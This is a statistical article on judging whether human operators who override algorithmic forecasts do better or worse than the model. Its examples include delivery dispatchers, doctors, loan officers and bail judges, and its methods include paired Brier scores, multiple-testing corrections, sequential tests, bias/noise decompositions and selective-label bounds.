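The analyst must choose how many covariances to include. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) reports Diebold and Mariano's observation that errors in ideal k-step-ahead forecasts correlate over at most k − 1 steps. By that rule, same-day forecasts need no covariances. But a dispatcher who misjudges a three-day storm isn't an ideal forecaster, so including two or three is safer.

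The test needs a correction when there are few days. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies the usual one, by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold. For forecasts one step ahead, the correction multiplies the statistic by √((n − 1)/n) and compares the result with a t distribution. With ten days, the statistic shrinks by 5% and the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.26.

### Too few events

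When the event is rare, even a long log may contain little evidence. If the dispatcher raises the chance of a lost parcel from 0.001 to 0.01 and is exactly right, there is a 13% chance that no parcel goes missing in 200 such overrides. Every D is then the same tiny loss, +0.000099, and because the values don't vary, the Diebold–Mariano statistic makes her look worse than the system with apparently infinite confidence. For her advantage to reach two standard errors would take nearly 2,000 overrides, about twenty of them on lost parcels.

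Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves a related result for prediction intervals and forecasts of extreme financial losses. When few outcomes fall outside the forecast range, the Diebold–Mariano test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, regardless of which is better. Coelho concludes that the effective sample size is the number of those outcomes. In 250-day records for seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one. Brier scores are a different case, but the same mechanism appears with the lost parcels, so an analyst should count the events before trusting the test.

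### The worst of fifty

Suppose the firm has fifty dispatchers, all exactly as good as the model, and each has a standard error of 0.04. Chance alone will give the worst-scoring dispatcher a mean D of about +0.09, and there is a 68% chance that at least one will appear worse than the model by two standard errors. A manager who picks the lowest-ranked dispatcher and then tests that person as if there were no others will often mistake bad luck for poor judgment.

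Shrinkage corrects the estimates. It pulls each dispatcher's mean D towards the group's mean, and pulls harder when the record is short:

adjusted D = group mean + B × (observed D − group mean), where B = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the dispatchers' true values. The analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed means. If the observed means have a standard deviation of 0.05 and each standard error is 0.04, the estimate of τ² is 0.0025 − 0.0016 = 0.0009, so the estimate of τ is 0.03.

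Suppose the group mean is zero. Dana has a mean D of +0.10 and a standard error of 0.04. Eli has a mean D of +0.07, but he has four times as many overrides, so his standard error is 0.02.

| | Observed D | SE | B | Adjusted D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +0.10 | 0.04 | 0.36 | +0.036 |
| Eli | +0.07 | 0.02 | 0.69 | +0.048 |

Eli is probably doing more damage per override than Dana, although Dana's record looks worse. If the true values follow a bell curve, the chance of being no worse than the model is about 7% for Dana and about 0.2% for Eli.

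Shrinkage improves the estimates but doesn't by itself limit false accusations. The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of people tested. With fifty dispatchers, each test needs a p-value (the chance of a result at least this bad from someone no worse than the model) below 0.001. This keeps the chance of even one false accusation below 5%, but detecting a true gap of 0.08 with a one-sided test takes about 325 overrides per dispatcher instead of 130.

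A milder method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of accusations that are false. Suppose the five smallest of fifty p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028, 0.009 and 0.03. To limit that share to 10%, the analyst compares them with 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.010, which rise in steps of 0.10/50. She finds the last p-value below its limit and flags everyone up to it, here three people. Bonferroni would flag one, and uncorrected tests would flag all five. The milder method suits a firm that is choosing whose overrides to review. If a dispatcher could lose her job over the result, Bonferroni seems fairer.

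### Looking every week

A dashboard creates the same problem with a single dispatcher, because each look at her record is another chance for it to cross the significance threshold by luck. If a manager runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, a break-even dispatcher has about a 19% chance of being accused, and that chance approaches 100% if the manager keeps testing indefinitely.

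In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) simulated two forecasters who were always equally far from the true probability. When they applied the Diebold–Mariano test after every outcome, the cumulative false alarm rate passed 5% after roughly 100 outcomes and kept rising.

Their remedy lets the manager look as often as she likes. For an override log, it works like this:

1. Decide which cases count before their outcomes are known. Overrides qualify, because the log marks them at the time.
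2. When an outcome arrives, compute D and add it to a running sum, S.
3. Subtract the average of all earlier values of D from the new one, square the result, and add it to a second running sum, V.
4. Compute E = exp(λS − ψ(λ)V), where ψ(λ) = (−ln(1 − 2λ) − 2λ)/4 and λ is a number between 0 and 0.5 that the analyst chose at the start.
5. Flag the dispatcher if E ever reaches 20.

E behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that the dispatcher is worse than the model. Her losses to the model raise S, which increases his money, while V reduces it to account for noise. If her true average has never been worse than the model's, his expected money is at most 1 whenever he stops. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is then at most one in twenty, however often the manager checks.

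The best λ depends on the size of the gap, which nobody knows beforehand, so Choe and Ramdas average E over many values of λ. Adding a second bet in the other direction, with a threshold of 40 for each bet, gives a 95% confidence interval that holds at all times simultaneously. They call this a confidence sequence.

This freedom requires more overrides. In the delivery example, with λ near its best value of 0.27, E takes roughly 220 overrides on average to reach 20, whereas a single planned test needs about 130 for 80% power. Choe and Ramdas found a smaller delay in a simulation where one forecaster pulled ahead late in the record, with their method detecting the change nearly as quickly as the standard tests.

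They also compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The odds had the better Brier score, with an interval of 0.0006 to 0.0027 for the difference, but it took about 10,000 games for the interval to exclude zero. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to many forecasters at once. It compares their losses on the same events, so it doesn't directly apply to dispatchers, who override different parcels.

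The method doesn't require independent cases or a dispatcher whose skill stays constant. The tradeoff is that it covers only the record so far, and predicting next month's overrides requires assuming that she and her route won't change. The method also requires each outcome to arrive before the next forecast. A dispatcher who changes ten forecasts in one morning violates this requirement, but the firm can treat the day's mean D as a single observation. Loans that take years to resolve are harder to handle. Choe and Ramdas offer more conservative versions for delayed outcomes and describe a more powerful one as an open problem.

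## Telling bias from noise, different costs and private information

A log with enough overrides can show that a dispatcher forecasts worse than the model, but not why. She may err consistently in one direction, err at random, overreact to real knowledge, or care more than the firm does about missed warnings. The remedy depends on the cause. The firm can subtract a consistent bias from her forecasts, but it can't subtract random error. If she overreacts to real knowledge, ignoring her forecasts would lose that knowledge.

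### Signed error

The simplest check for bias is the mean signed error, the average of h − y over the overrides. The Brier score can't show the direction of the errors because squaring removes the sign.

The dispatcher who raised ten forecasts from 0.20 to 0.60 has a mean signed error of +0.30, since three of the ten parcels were late. The model's is −0.10. Farah also overrides ten forecasts, all of them 0.40. She raises five to 0.70 and lowers five to 0.10, and two parcels in each group arrive late. Her mean signed error is zero, yet she scores 0.33 against the model's 0.24. Both dispatchers score worse than the model by nearly the same amount (0.08 and 0.09), but only the first overestimates the chance of lateness on average.

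An average away from zero can be due to chance. If an operator's forecasts were right, the sum of h − y over independent overrides would have a variance equal to the sum of h(1 − h). The first dispatcher's sum is 3, and its standard deviation would be √(10 × 0.24), or 1.55. Her sum is therefore 1.9 standard deviations from zero, which is suggestive at best. With forty overrides in the same pattern, it would be 3.9 standard deviations from zero.

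Sorting Farah's forecasts by the number she typed makes any random scatter look like bias, because it groups the errors that went too high together and those that went too low together. Her high forecasts have a mean signed error of +0.30 and her low ones −0.30, which a manager might misread as exaggeration in both directions. An analyst looking for bias against one kind of case has to define the kinds by facts that were fixed before Farah typed her forecast, such as the route or the weather.

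Whether an error counts as noise or bias also depends on what the log records. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites Eren and Mocan's finding that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team. The paper classes this as noise because the games have nothing to do with the defendants. An analyst whose log included the team's results would see that the errors after these losses run in one direction, and would call them bias.

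### Calibration and discrimination

An operator is calibrated if events happen about as often as she forecasts. For example, about 70% of the parcels she gives a 0.70 chance of being late should arrive late. She discriminates, in the statistical sense, if parcels with different forecasts arrive late at different rates. An operator who gives every parcel the overall rate of lateness is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate.

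In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into these two qualities and a third term. Group the cases by forecast, so that group k has n_k of the n cases, a forecast h_k and an event rate ȳ_k. Then

Brier score = ȳ(1 − ȳ) + Σ(n_k/n)(h_k − ȳ_k)² − Σ(n_k/n)(ȳ_k − ȳ)²

The first term is uncertainty, the score of someone who always forecasts the overall rate. It is the same for operator and model on the same cases, so it cancels in a paired difference. The second term is miscalibration, and the third is discrimination, which lowers the score.

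| | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher who raised ten | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Model on her parcels | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Farah | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Model on Farah's parcels | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The two dispatchers have the same miscalibration, although one is biased and the other is noisy. Poor calibration therefore doesn't imply bias, and an analyst who reports only Murphy's terms can't tell the two apart. Yates's split distinguishes them because it separates mean bias from dispersion. According to Merkle and Hartman, Yates also calculated the smallest spread that a forecaster would need to track the outcomes as well as she did, and counted any spread above that as excess. Farah's forecasts don't track the outcomes at all, so her whole spread of 0.09 is excess. Merkle and Hartman warn that excess spread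 is hard to compare across forecasters, because it depends on how well each one tracked the outcomes.

Small groups also distort Murphy's terms. Even if Farah's forecasts of 0.70 and 0.10 had been exactly right, groups of five parcels would show an average miscalibration of 0.03 by chance. Real forecasts take many values, so the analyst has to round them into bins, and narrow bins leave even fewer parcels in each group.

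### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) take a different approach, the BIN model. They explain it with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 25%.

- A forecaster who learns the first toss gives 0.50 after heads and 0 after tails. Her forecasts vary, but the variation tracks the outcome, so it is information.
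- A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one gives the same mix of 0.50 and 0. His variation is all noise.
- A forecaster who learns nothing, but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, gives 0.36 in every round. That is bias.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity, Z*, which is the sum of everything that affects the outcome. Z* follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has her own reading of Z*, called Z.

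bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = cov(Z, Z*)

noise = var(Z) − cov(Z, Z*)

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would be omniscience. The forecaster reports Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. This formula assumes that the forecaster is unaware of her own bias and noise. If she knew about them, she would correct for them, and her forecasts would look exactly like those of an unbiased, noise-free person with less information.

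The method compares two groups of forecasters on the same events. It sets one group's bias, information and noise to the other's values, one at a time, and records how much the expected Brier score changes at each step. These changes depend on the order of the steps, so the method averages them over all six orders.

For an override log, the two groups would be the system and the dispatchers, and the data would be f and h for each overridden parcel. The analysis might split a mean D of +0.08 into +0.10 from noise, +0.03 from bias and −0.05 from extra information. The firm would then know that its dispatchers had useful extra information, but that the noise in their forecasts outweighed its benefit.

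I would be cautious about applying the model to individual dispatchers. It assigns every member of a group the same bias, information and noise, so it can't distinguish one dispatcher from another. It also treats events as independent, which they aren't during a storm, although Satopää and colleagues found in simulations that the estimates held up reasonably well under some dependence. The model also needs a lot of data. Their comparisons used 87 to 191 questions, with a median of more than 50 forecasters per group on each question, whereas an overridden parcel has only one dispatcher and one model.

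Their results are still a good reason not to assume that a poor record means bias. They applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and was funded by the US intelligence community. In the baseline groups, removing noise would have cut the Brier score by about half, and removing bias or filling in missing information would have cut it by about a quarter each. The organisers gave one group a course in probabilistic reasoning designed to reduce bias. The course lowered individuals' Brier scores by 6.2% through less noise and by only 0.8% through less bias.

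Noise here means any variation that doesn't track the outcome, so software can be noisy too, even if it always gives the same answer to the same input. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the BIN model to language models trained with different scoring rules. The version trained on the Brier score improved mainly because its forecasts carried more information, and hardly at all because they were less noisy. The version trained on the logarithmic score had the least noise of the trained versions.

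Noise alone can produce a signed error. Suppose a forecaster has no bias in the BIN sense and a noise of 1, about the level of the tournament's untrained individuals, and she forecasts events that happen 20% of the time. Her readings of Z scatter evenly around the right value. But a probability can't go below zero, so the low readings lower her forecasts less than the high ones raise them, and her forecasts average 0.28. Her signed error of +0.08 comes from noise, so the remedy is to make her steadier rather than to tell her she is too pessimistic.

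### Testing for private information

Information in the BIN sense may be information the model already has. The firm needs to know whether the operator's forecast adds anything once f is known, and a regression gives a quick answer. Let β be the share of her changes that the outcomes bear out:

β = Σ(h − f)(y − f) / Σ(h − f)²

If β is 1, her changes were the right size on average. If it is 0, they had no relation to what happened. The paired Brier difference then follows exactly:

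mean D = (1 − 2β) × mean of (h − f)²

An operator beats the model only if β is above one half. If β is between 0 and one half, the operator moves in the right direction but does worse than the model.

Suppose Grace makes the same changes as Farah, from 0.40 to 0.70 or 0.10, but in the long run 50% of the parcels she raises are late and 30% of those she lowers. She can tell riskier parcels from safer ones, but her β is only one third and she loses to the model by 0.03. If she had moved each forecast by 0.10 instead of 0.30, she would have beaten it by 0.01. A β of one third is two standard errors above zero only after about 90 such overrides.

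β can also give credit for nothing. The dispatcher who raised ten forecasts by 0.40 has a β of 0.25, but she needn't have known anything about any particular parcel, because the model was ten points too low on the whole batch. To remove this, the analyst can regress y on f and h together, with a constant, over every reviewed case, using h = f for the acceptances. The constant and the coefficient on f absorb the errors that run through all the model's forecasts. The coefficient on h then reflects what the operator knows about individual cases. A logistic regression on log-odds does the same job without predicting probabilities below 0 or above 1.

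Any regression assumes a shape for the model's errors, and if the shape is wrong, h may pick up the difference. Alur and colleagues designed a test that avoids this:

1. Pair up cases that look the same to the model.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the operator's two forecasts.
3. Score the swapped record.
4. Repeat this a thousand times. The share of swapped records that score as well as the real one or better is, roughly, the p-value.

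Swapping the operator's forecasts between two cases with identical model data tends to worsen her score if she knows something beyond that data, but makes no difference on average if she doesn't.

The test pairs each parcel whose forecast Grace raised with one whose forecast she lowered. In 35% of pairs, the raised parcel is late and the lowered one is on time, so swapping her two forecasts would worsen her score. In 15%, the outcomes are reversed and a swap would improve it. In the remaining half, both parcels have the same outcome and a swap would change nothing. Over 100 pairs, a 35 to 15 split is strong evidence that Grace knows something about which parcels will be late. The test depends only on which forecast in each pair was higher, so it can detect this knowledge even though she exaggerates.

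Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine patient characteristics to estimate the need for admission. The outcome was whether the patient later needed an urgent procedure, died within 30 days, or went home and came back within 30 days.

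The doctors' decisions were correct for 55% of the patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was correct for 79%. But among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in only 2 (p < 0.001). The doctors could tell apart patients the score could not distinguish, perhaps because they had asked about blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

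No algorithm that uses only those nine characteristics could capture what the doctors knew, but one that also used a tenth characteristic might. The same caution applies more strongly if a firm pairs parcels on f alone, which Alur and colleagues treat as a special case of the test. Passing would then show only that the dispatcher improves on this model. She may be looking at rainfall figures that the firm has on file but the model doesn't use, in which case the firm could simply add them to the model's inputs.

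The test needs many pairs because most carry no information. Among 100 pairs of patients, a swap mattered in only six, which split five to one, and the p-value was 0.061. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts it to college advisers, whose purpose is to affect the outcome. This version checks whether advisers' actions predict students' later results beyond what administrative data would predict. A positive result is necessary to show that advisers aim their help well, but it isn't sufficient, because helping students picked at random could also improve their results and produce one.

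### Real information, badly weighted

Grace exaggerates everything equally. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied a different mistake, which they call naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something about the case that the algorithm doesn't. They therefore rely on the algorithm too much when their private information is valuable and too little when it isn't.

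A single β can hide this entirely. Suppose a dispatcher always types the midpoint between her hunch and the model's forecast, which is 0.20 for every parcel. For twelve ordinary parcels her hunch is 0.40, so she types 0.30, but the model's forecast is right. For a thirteenth she knows that a bridge has closed and that the true chance is 0.90, but she types only 0.55. Her β over all thirteen is expected to be almost exactly 1, which looks like perfect weighting, although she makes only half the adjustment that the bridge closure warrants. The analyst would see this by calculating β separately for overrides with and without a stated reason.

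In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict the demand for 20 products. Participants leaned towards constant weights, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used lowered the error by 25%, even when they weren't told how it combined them. This makes sense because people need to know what information the algorithm has to work out what it lacks. A third experiment steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and the error fell by 34%.

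*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports a similar change to the override screen. It proposes asking people how much their private information should shift the algorithm's forecast, instead of asking them for a whole new forecast. In its mathematical model, asking for the adjustment works better as long as people make random errors when they process the data that the algorithm also has. The two questions would work equally well for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Experiments with students and online workers agreed with the theory.

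Operators may also count the same fact twice. A dispatcher sees rain and raises a forecast from 0.20 to 0.35, although the forecast already included the rain's effect. An abstract by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), reports this mistake in radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two. The abstract concludes that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls ignoring this overlap "correlation neglect". In its model, the benefit of a recommendation depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

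An average over all overrides can also hide a group of very good ones. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) had 1,083 people each make 25 hiring decisions in an online game. Participants saw only the role an applicant wanted, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. A perfectly rational player who knew either fact alone would be right 76% of the time. All Engineering applicants were good, and participants had a chart showing this.

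With an algorithm built to make the best predictions, participants overrode 19.7% of recommendations and were right in 76.2% of decisions. Following the algorithm every time would have given 76%, so the overrides barely changed overall accuracy. Since exactly one of the two options is right in each case, about half of the overrides must have been correct. But participants often overrode recommendations not to hire Engineering applicants, and those overrides were always right, so the other overrides must have been wrong more often than right.

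Another group had an algorithm that ignored Engineering applicants and gave the best advice for everyone else. Its recommendations were less accurate on their own: given the mix of applicants, following them every time would have been right in 72% of cases. Participants overrode it more often, 25.6% of the time, and were right in 81.6% of cases, so roughly seven in ten of their overrides were correct. The participants came from the same pool and played the same game, so the quality of their overrides depended heavily on which algorithm they were overriding. The game was simple, however, and participants knew exactly what information the algorithm lacked, which most real operators don't.

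### Different beliefs and different costs

An operator can agree with a forecast and still override the system's action, because she may use a different cut-off from the firm's. Suppose a firm considers a missed warning and a needless text equally bad, so it texts customers when the chance of a late parcel is above 0.50. The model gives ten parcels a 0.40 chance of being late and sends no texts. A dispatcher accepts the 0.40 but thinks a missed warning is three times as bad as a needless text, which makes her cut-off 0.25, so she sends all ten. If four parcels are late, she has made six errors and the model would have made four. Under her weighting, however, her errors total 6 and the model's would total 12. Training her to forecast better wouldn't resolve this, because she and the firm disagree about how bad a missed warning is compared with a needless text.

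If the log records the dispatcher's own probability, h, a difference over costs is easy to identify because h equals the system's forecast, f, and only the action changes. If the log records only actions, the analyst can check which forecasts she overrides. A dispatcher who differs only over costs reverses every forecast between 0.25 and 0.50 and none outside that range, whereas one whose beliefs differ will override the forecast for one parcel at 0.40 and accept the same forecast for the next.

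In the swap test, a person who only has a different cut-off shows no private information, because she treats two parcels with the same f in the same way and swapping her decisions changes nothing. The analyst also doesn't have to settle the costs of the two errors, because a harmful swap turns two correct decisions into one miss and one false alarm, which is worse whatever those costs are.

Much of the emergency doctors' apparent failure reflects sensible caution, because sending a bleeding patient home is a worse mistake than an unnecessary admission. They admitted 86% of patients when about 42% turned out to need it. The rule that was right 79% of the time would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed care, while the doctors sent home about 1%. A fairer comparison is with the rule of admitting everyone with a score above 0, which also misses about 1%. That rule correctly discharges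 19% of the patients who don't need admission, while the doctors discharged 24%. So the doctors do slightly better than a rule matched to them on missed patients, much as Angelova and colleagues match judges and algorithms on release rates.

Even under a proper score, people don't always report the probabilities they believe. In the forecasting tournament, Satopää and colleagues found that the elite forecasters became more biased than ordinary teams about ten days before questions closed, with forecasts that were too low. They suspect that these forecasters were trying to come first. Someone who believes 0.05 but reports 0.005 slightly improves their Brier score on each of the many events that don't happen, and worsens it much more on the rare one that does. This makes their expected score worse but may improve their chance of winning. The researchers can't confirm that this was the motive,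 but a firm that gives a prize to the dispatcher with the best score should expect some of the same behavior.

### Bias by group

To test for bias against a kind of case, the analyst calculates the mean signed error for each kind separately. Suppose the model correctly forecasts 0.30 in two districts, and a dispatcher raises 200 forecasts in the north to 0.40 and lowers 200 in the south to 0.20. Her signed error is zero overall, +0.10 in the north and −0.10 in the south. The gap of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.046, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 30 overrides in each district, the standard error would be 0.118, and the gap could easily be due to chance. A gap in h − f alone wouldn't show bias, since she might be correcting the model. Checking twenty kinds of case requires the same protection against false alarms as checking twenty dispatchers.

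Scoring only the overrides can miss serious bias in which forecasts an operator corrects. Suppose the model understates the probability of a delay by 0.10 in two districts. A dispatcher raises the northern forecasts by 0.10 and accepts the southern ones. Her overrides have no signed error and a better Brier score than the model's forecasts, but customers in the south still get forecasts that are 0.10 too low. The analyst should therefore calculate the signed error of the final forecasts over every reviewed case, including those the operator accepted, especially when comparing groups of people.

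Two groups can both have an average signed error of zero and still get forecasts of different quality. If a dispatcher knows the north well but her forecasts for the south scatter randomly around the true values, her signed errors average to zero in both districts, but southern customers get worse warnings. Comparing mean D between the groups would show the difference.

When the log holds only actions, comparing outcomes between groups can mislead. Suppose a loan officer overrides a refusal whenever she believes the applicant has at least a 90% chance of repaying, and her estimates are accurate. If most of the applicants she approves from one group have a 91% chance and most from another have a 99% chance, the first group will default about nine times as often. She will look lenient towards the first group and harsh towards the second, even though she applies the same standard to both. To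 detect a double standard, we would need to compare repayment rates among the applicants she only just approved in each group, but the log doesn't record which applicants those were.

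## When the decision hides or changes the outcome

The loan officer's log also has no outcome for anyone she refused, because nobody finds out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan the bank never made. The delivery firm, by contrast, learned when every parcel arrived.

In medicine, the doctor's decision can change the outcome that gets logged. A doctor who expects a patient to deteriorate will treat him, and if the treatment works, the patient stays well and the doctor's forecast looks wrong. This is more dangerous than a missing outcome, because an analyst can see that an outcome is missing, but a changed outcome looks like any other entry.

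### Missing outcomes

Outcomes that appear only for cases decided one way are called selective labels. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses bail as its main example. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on estimating a test's accuracy when only some patients go on to have the definitive test.

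*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but weren't observed from outcomes that never occurred. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test could show which. An applicant who was refused a loan never had one to repay. The bank could check whether he repaid another lender, but that loan may have had a different size and interest rate.

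Selective labels affect overrides unevenly. The bank learns how a loan turned out only if the officer approves it, so it can check her decision to approve someone the system would refuse, but not her decision to refuse someone the system would approve. A score based on the available outcomes therefore covers only her lenient overrides, and her harsh ones wouldn't count against her even if all of them were mistakes. In the bail cases that Angelova and colleagues studied, slightly more than half of the overrides were harsh.

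The system's forecasts can also get worse if the bank trains the model only on people it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy case in which a model accepts anyone whose score, θx, is at least zero. With any positive θ, it accepts only people with x = 1, all of whom have the outcome y = 1. Retraining on those people pushes θ to the highest value allowed, because nothing in their data favors a lower one. If an officer outperforms a model like this, the reason may only be that the model learned little about the people the bank turns away.

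### What bounds can settle

The most cautious response to missing outcomes is to calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose 100 people apply for loans. The bank refuses 40 and accepts 60, of whom 12 default. The default rate among accepted applicants is 20%. Among all 100 applicants, it could be as low as 12%, if all 40 refused applicants would have repaid, or as high as 52%, if all 40 would have defaulted.

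The same calculation works for the paired Brier difference. Suppose the system gave each of the 40 refused applicants a 0.20 chance of default, and the officer refused them because she put that chance at 0.40. Her mean D is +0.12 if none would have defaulted and −0.28 if all would have, so her forecasts may be worse than the system's or much better.

For any two different forecasts between 0 and 1, D is positive for one outcome and negative for the other, so the bounds for a set of overrides with no observed outcomes always include zero.

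Bounds can still settle the question when few outcomes are missing. If the officer also has 100 overrides with known outcomes and a mean D of +0.08, her total loss on those is 8. Each hidden override could reduce that by at most 0.28, so it would take at least 29 of them to reverse the result. This ignores sampling error, which widens the range.

Assumptions narrow the bounds, but they may presuppose the answer. For example, assuming that refused applicants are at least as risky as accepted ones raises the lower bound on the overall default rate from 12% to 20%. The assumption is plausible, but it takes for granted that the officer can tell good risks from bad, which is part of what the bank is trying to find out.

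*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single figure, rather than bounds, under two further conditions. The first is that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded data, so that among applicants with identical records, the officer's refusals are unrelated to who would default. The second is overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. If the officer sees more than the data contain, the paper gives only bounds. The first condition fits override logs poorly because it rules out useful private information, which is the usual reason for letting an officer overrule the system.

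Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It uses standard measures for cases where the outcome is certain and experts' guesses, which it describes as imperfect, for the rest. Such guesses would be even less reliable as a check on an operator with the same training as the experts, because both may make the same mistakes.

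### Changed outcomes

Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient a 0.20 chance of deteriorating. A clinician raises the estimate to 0.80 and treats him, and he stays well. Her squared error is 0.64 and the model's is 0.04, so D is +0.60, even though she may have been right about the risk and her treatment may have prevented the deterioration.

More cases make this worse. Suppose 80 of 100 such patients would deteriorate without treatment. If treatment prevents deterioration in nine in ten of those 80, only 8 patients deteriorate, and the clinician's mean D is +0.50. It would be −0.36 if her forecasts were scored against what would have happened without treatment. Her forecasts were exactly right, but her score gets worse as the treatment becomes more effective.

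A decision can also make a forecast come true. A lender who thinks a borrower is risky may charge more interest, which makes the payments harder to meet. If the borrower then defaults, the lender's pessimism looks justified, whether or not it was at the start.

Sometimes the two forecasts are for different events. If the hospital trained its model on past patients, and doctors treated most of those who looked ill, the model's 0.20 is the risk under usual care. The clinician's 0.80 may be the risk without treatment, in which case both numbers could be right. The override screen should state the condition, for example "chance of deterioration within 24 hours without treatment", and the model has to forecast the same thing.

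Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, score every bail decision against the same baseline outcome, which is what the defendant would do if the judge released him without requiring money. In the hospital, the baseline outcome is what happens without treatment. Scoring against it no longer penalises the clinician for curing people, but the analyst still has to deal with missing data, because a treated patient's baseline outcome is unknown.

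The baseline outcome doesn't measure whether the decision did any good. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe an earlier scheme, by Imai and colleagues, that sorts defendants into three groups. Preventable cases would commit misconduct only if released, risky cases would do so either way, and safe cases would not do so either way. The baseline outcome treats preventable and risky cases alike. That is fine for grading a forecast of risk, but a clinician could score well by identifying patients whom her treatment doesn't help. Separating the two groups requires stronger assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions.

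### Sixty-two bail judges

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to score overrides despite missing outcomes. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of being arrested again. It recommended detention for the 16% with the highest rearrest score. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, which are the same two outcomes the tool scored.

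A simple comparison of misconduct rates would mix up skill and strictness. A judge who releases only the safest half of defendants should see less misconduct than a tool that releases 84%, even if she is bad at telling who is dangerous. Matching release rates avoids this. If she releases 80% of defendants, Angelova and colleagues ask what would have happened had the tool released the 80% with the lowest scores:

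ΔM = the judge's misconduct rate − the tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates measure misconduct only among people released. A judge who ranks defendants as the tool does but prefers a different cut-off has a ΔM of zero, so the measure distinguishes disagreement about who is risky from disagreement about how much risk to accept. A positive ΔM means the judge ranks defendants less accurately than the tool does.

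The second rate is hard to find, because the tool would release some defendants whom the judges detained. An analyst might use only the low-scoring defendants whom judges did release, but then

measured gap = ΔM + selection bias

where the selection bias is the misconduct rate that everyone below the cut-off would have if released, minus the rate among those whom judges actually released. Suppose a judge's rate is 15%. Released defendants below the matching cut-off have a rate of 12%, but it would be 14% if the courts had released everyone below it. The measured gap is 3 points, and 2 of them are selection bias. The bias disappears only if the judges' choices among these defendants had nothing to do with who would misbehave.

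### Estimating what the detained would have done

Judges in the city worked rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random. The judges therefore saw similar mixes of people, but they released different shares of them. If one judge released everyone below the tool's cut-off, none of those outcomes would be missing, and her cases alone would show the misconduct rate for everyone below the cut-off.

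Few judges are that lenient, so the study extrapolates. Suppose three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of the defendants below some cut-off, and their misconduct rates are 11%, 13% and 14%. A straight line through these points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%, so 15% is the estimate for the whole group. Angelova and colleagues fitted such a line to the data from all 62 judges, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. They repeated this at a range of cut-offs and joined the results into a curve. From the curve, they read the tool's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

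For the full population, the line gave a misconduct rate of 14.7%, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage points. Among the people the judges released, the rate was 15.9%. The judges had apparently released a slightly riskier group than they would have by choosing at random.

### How the judges did

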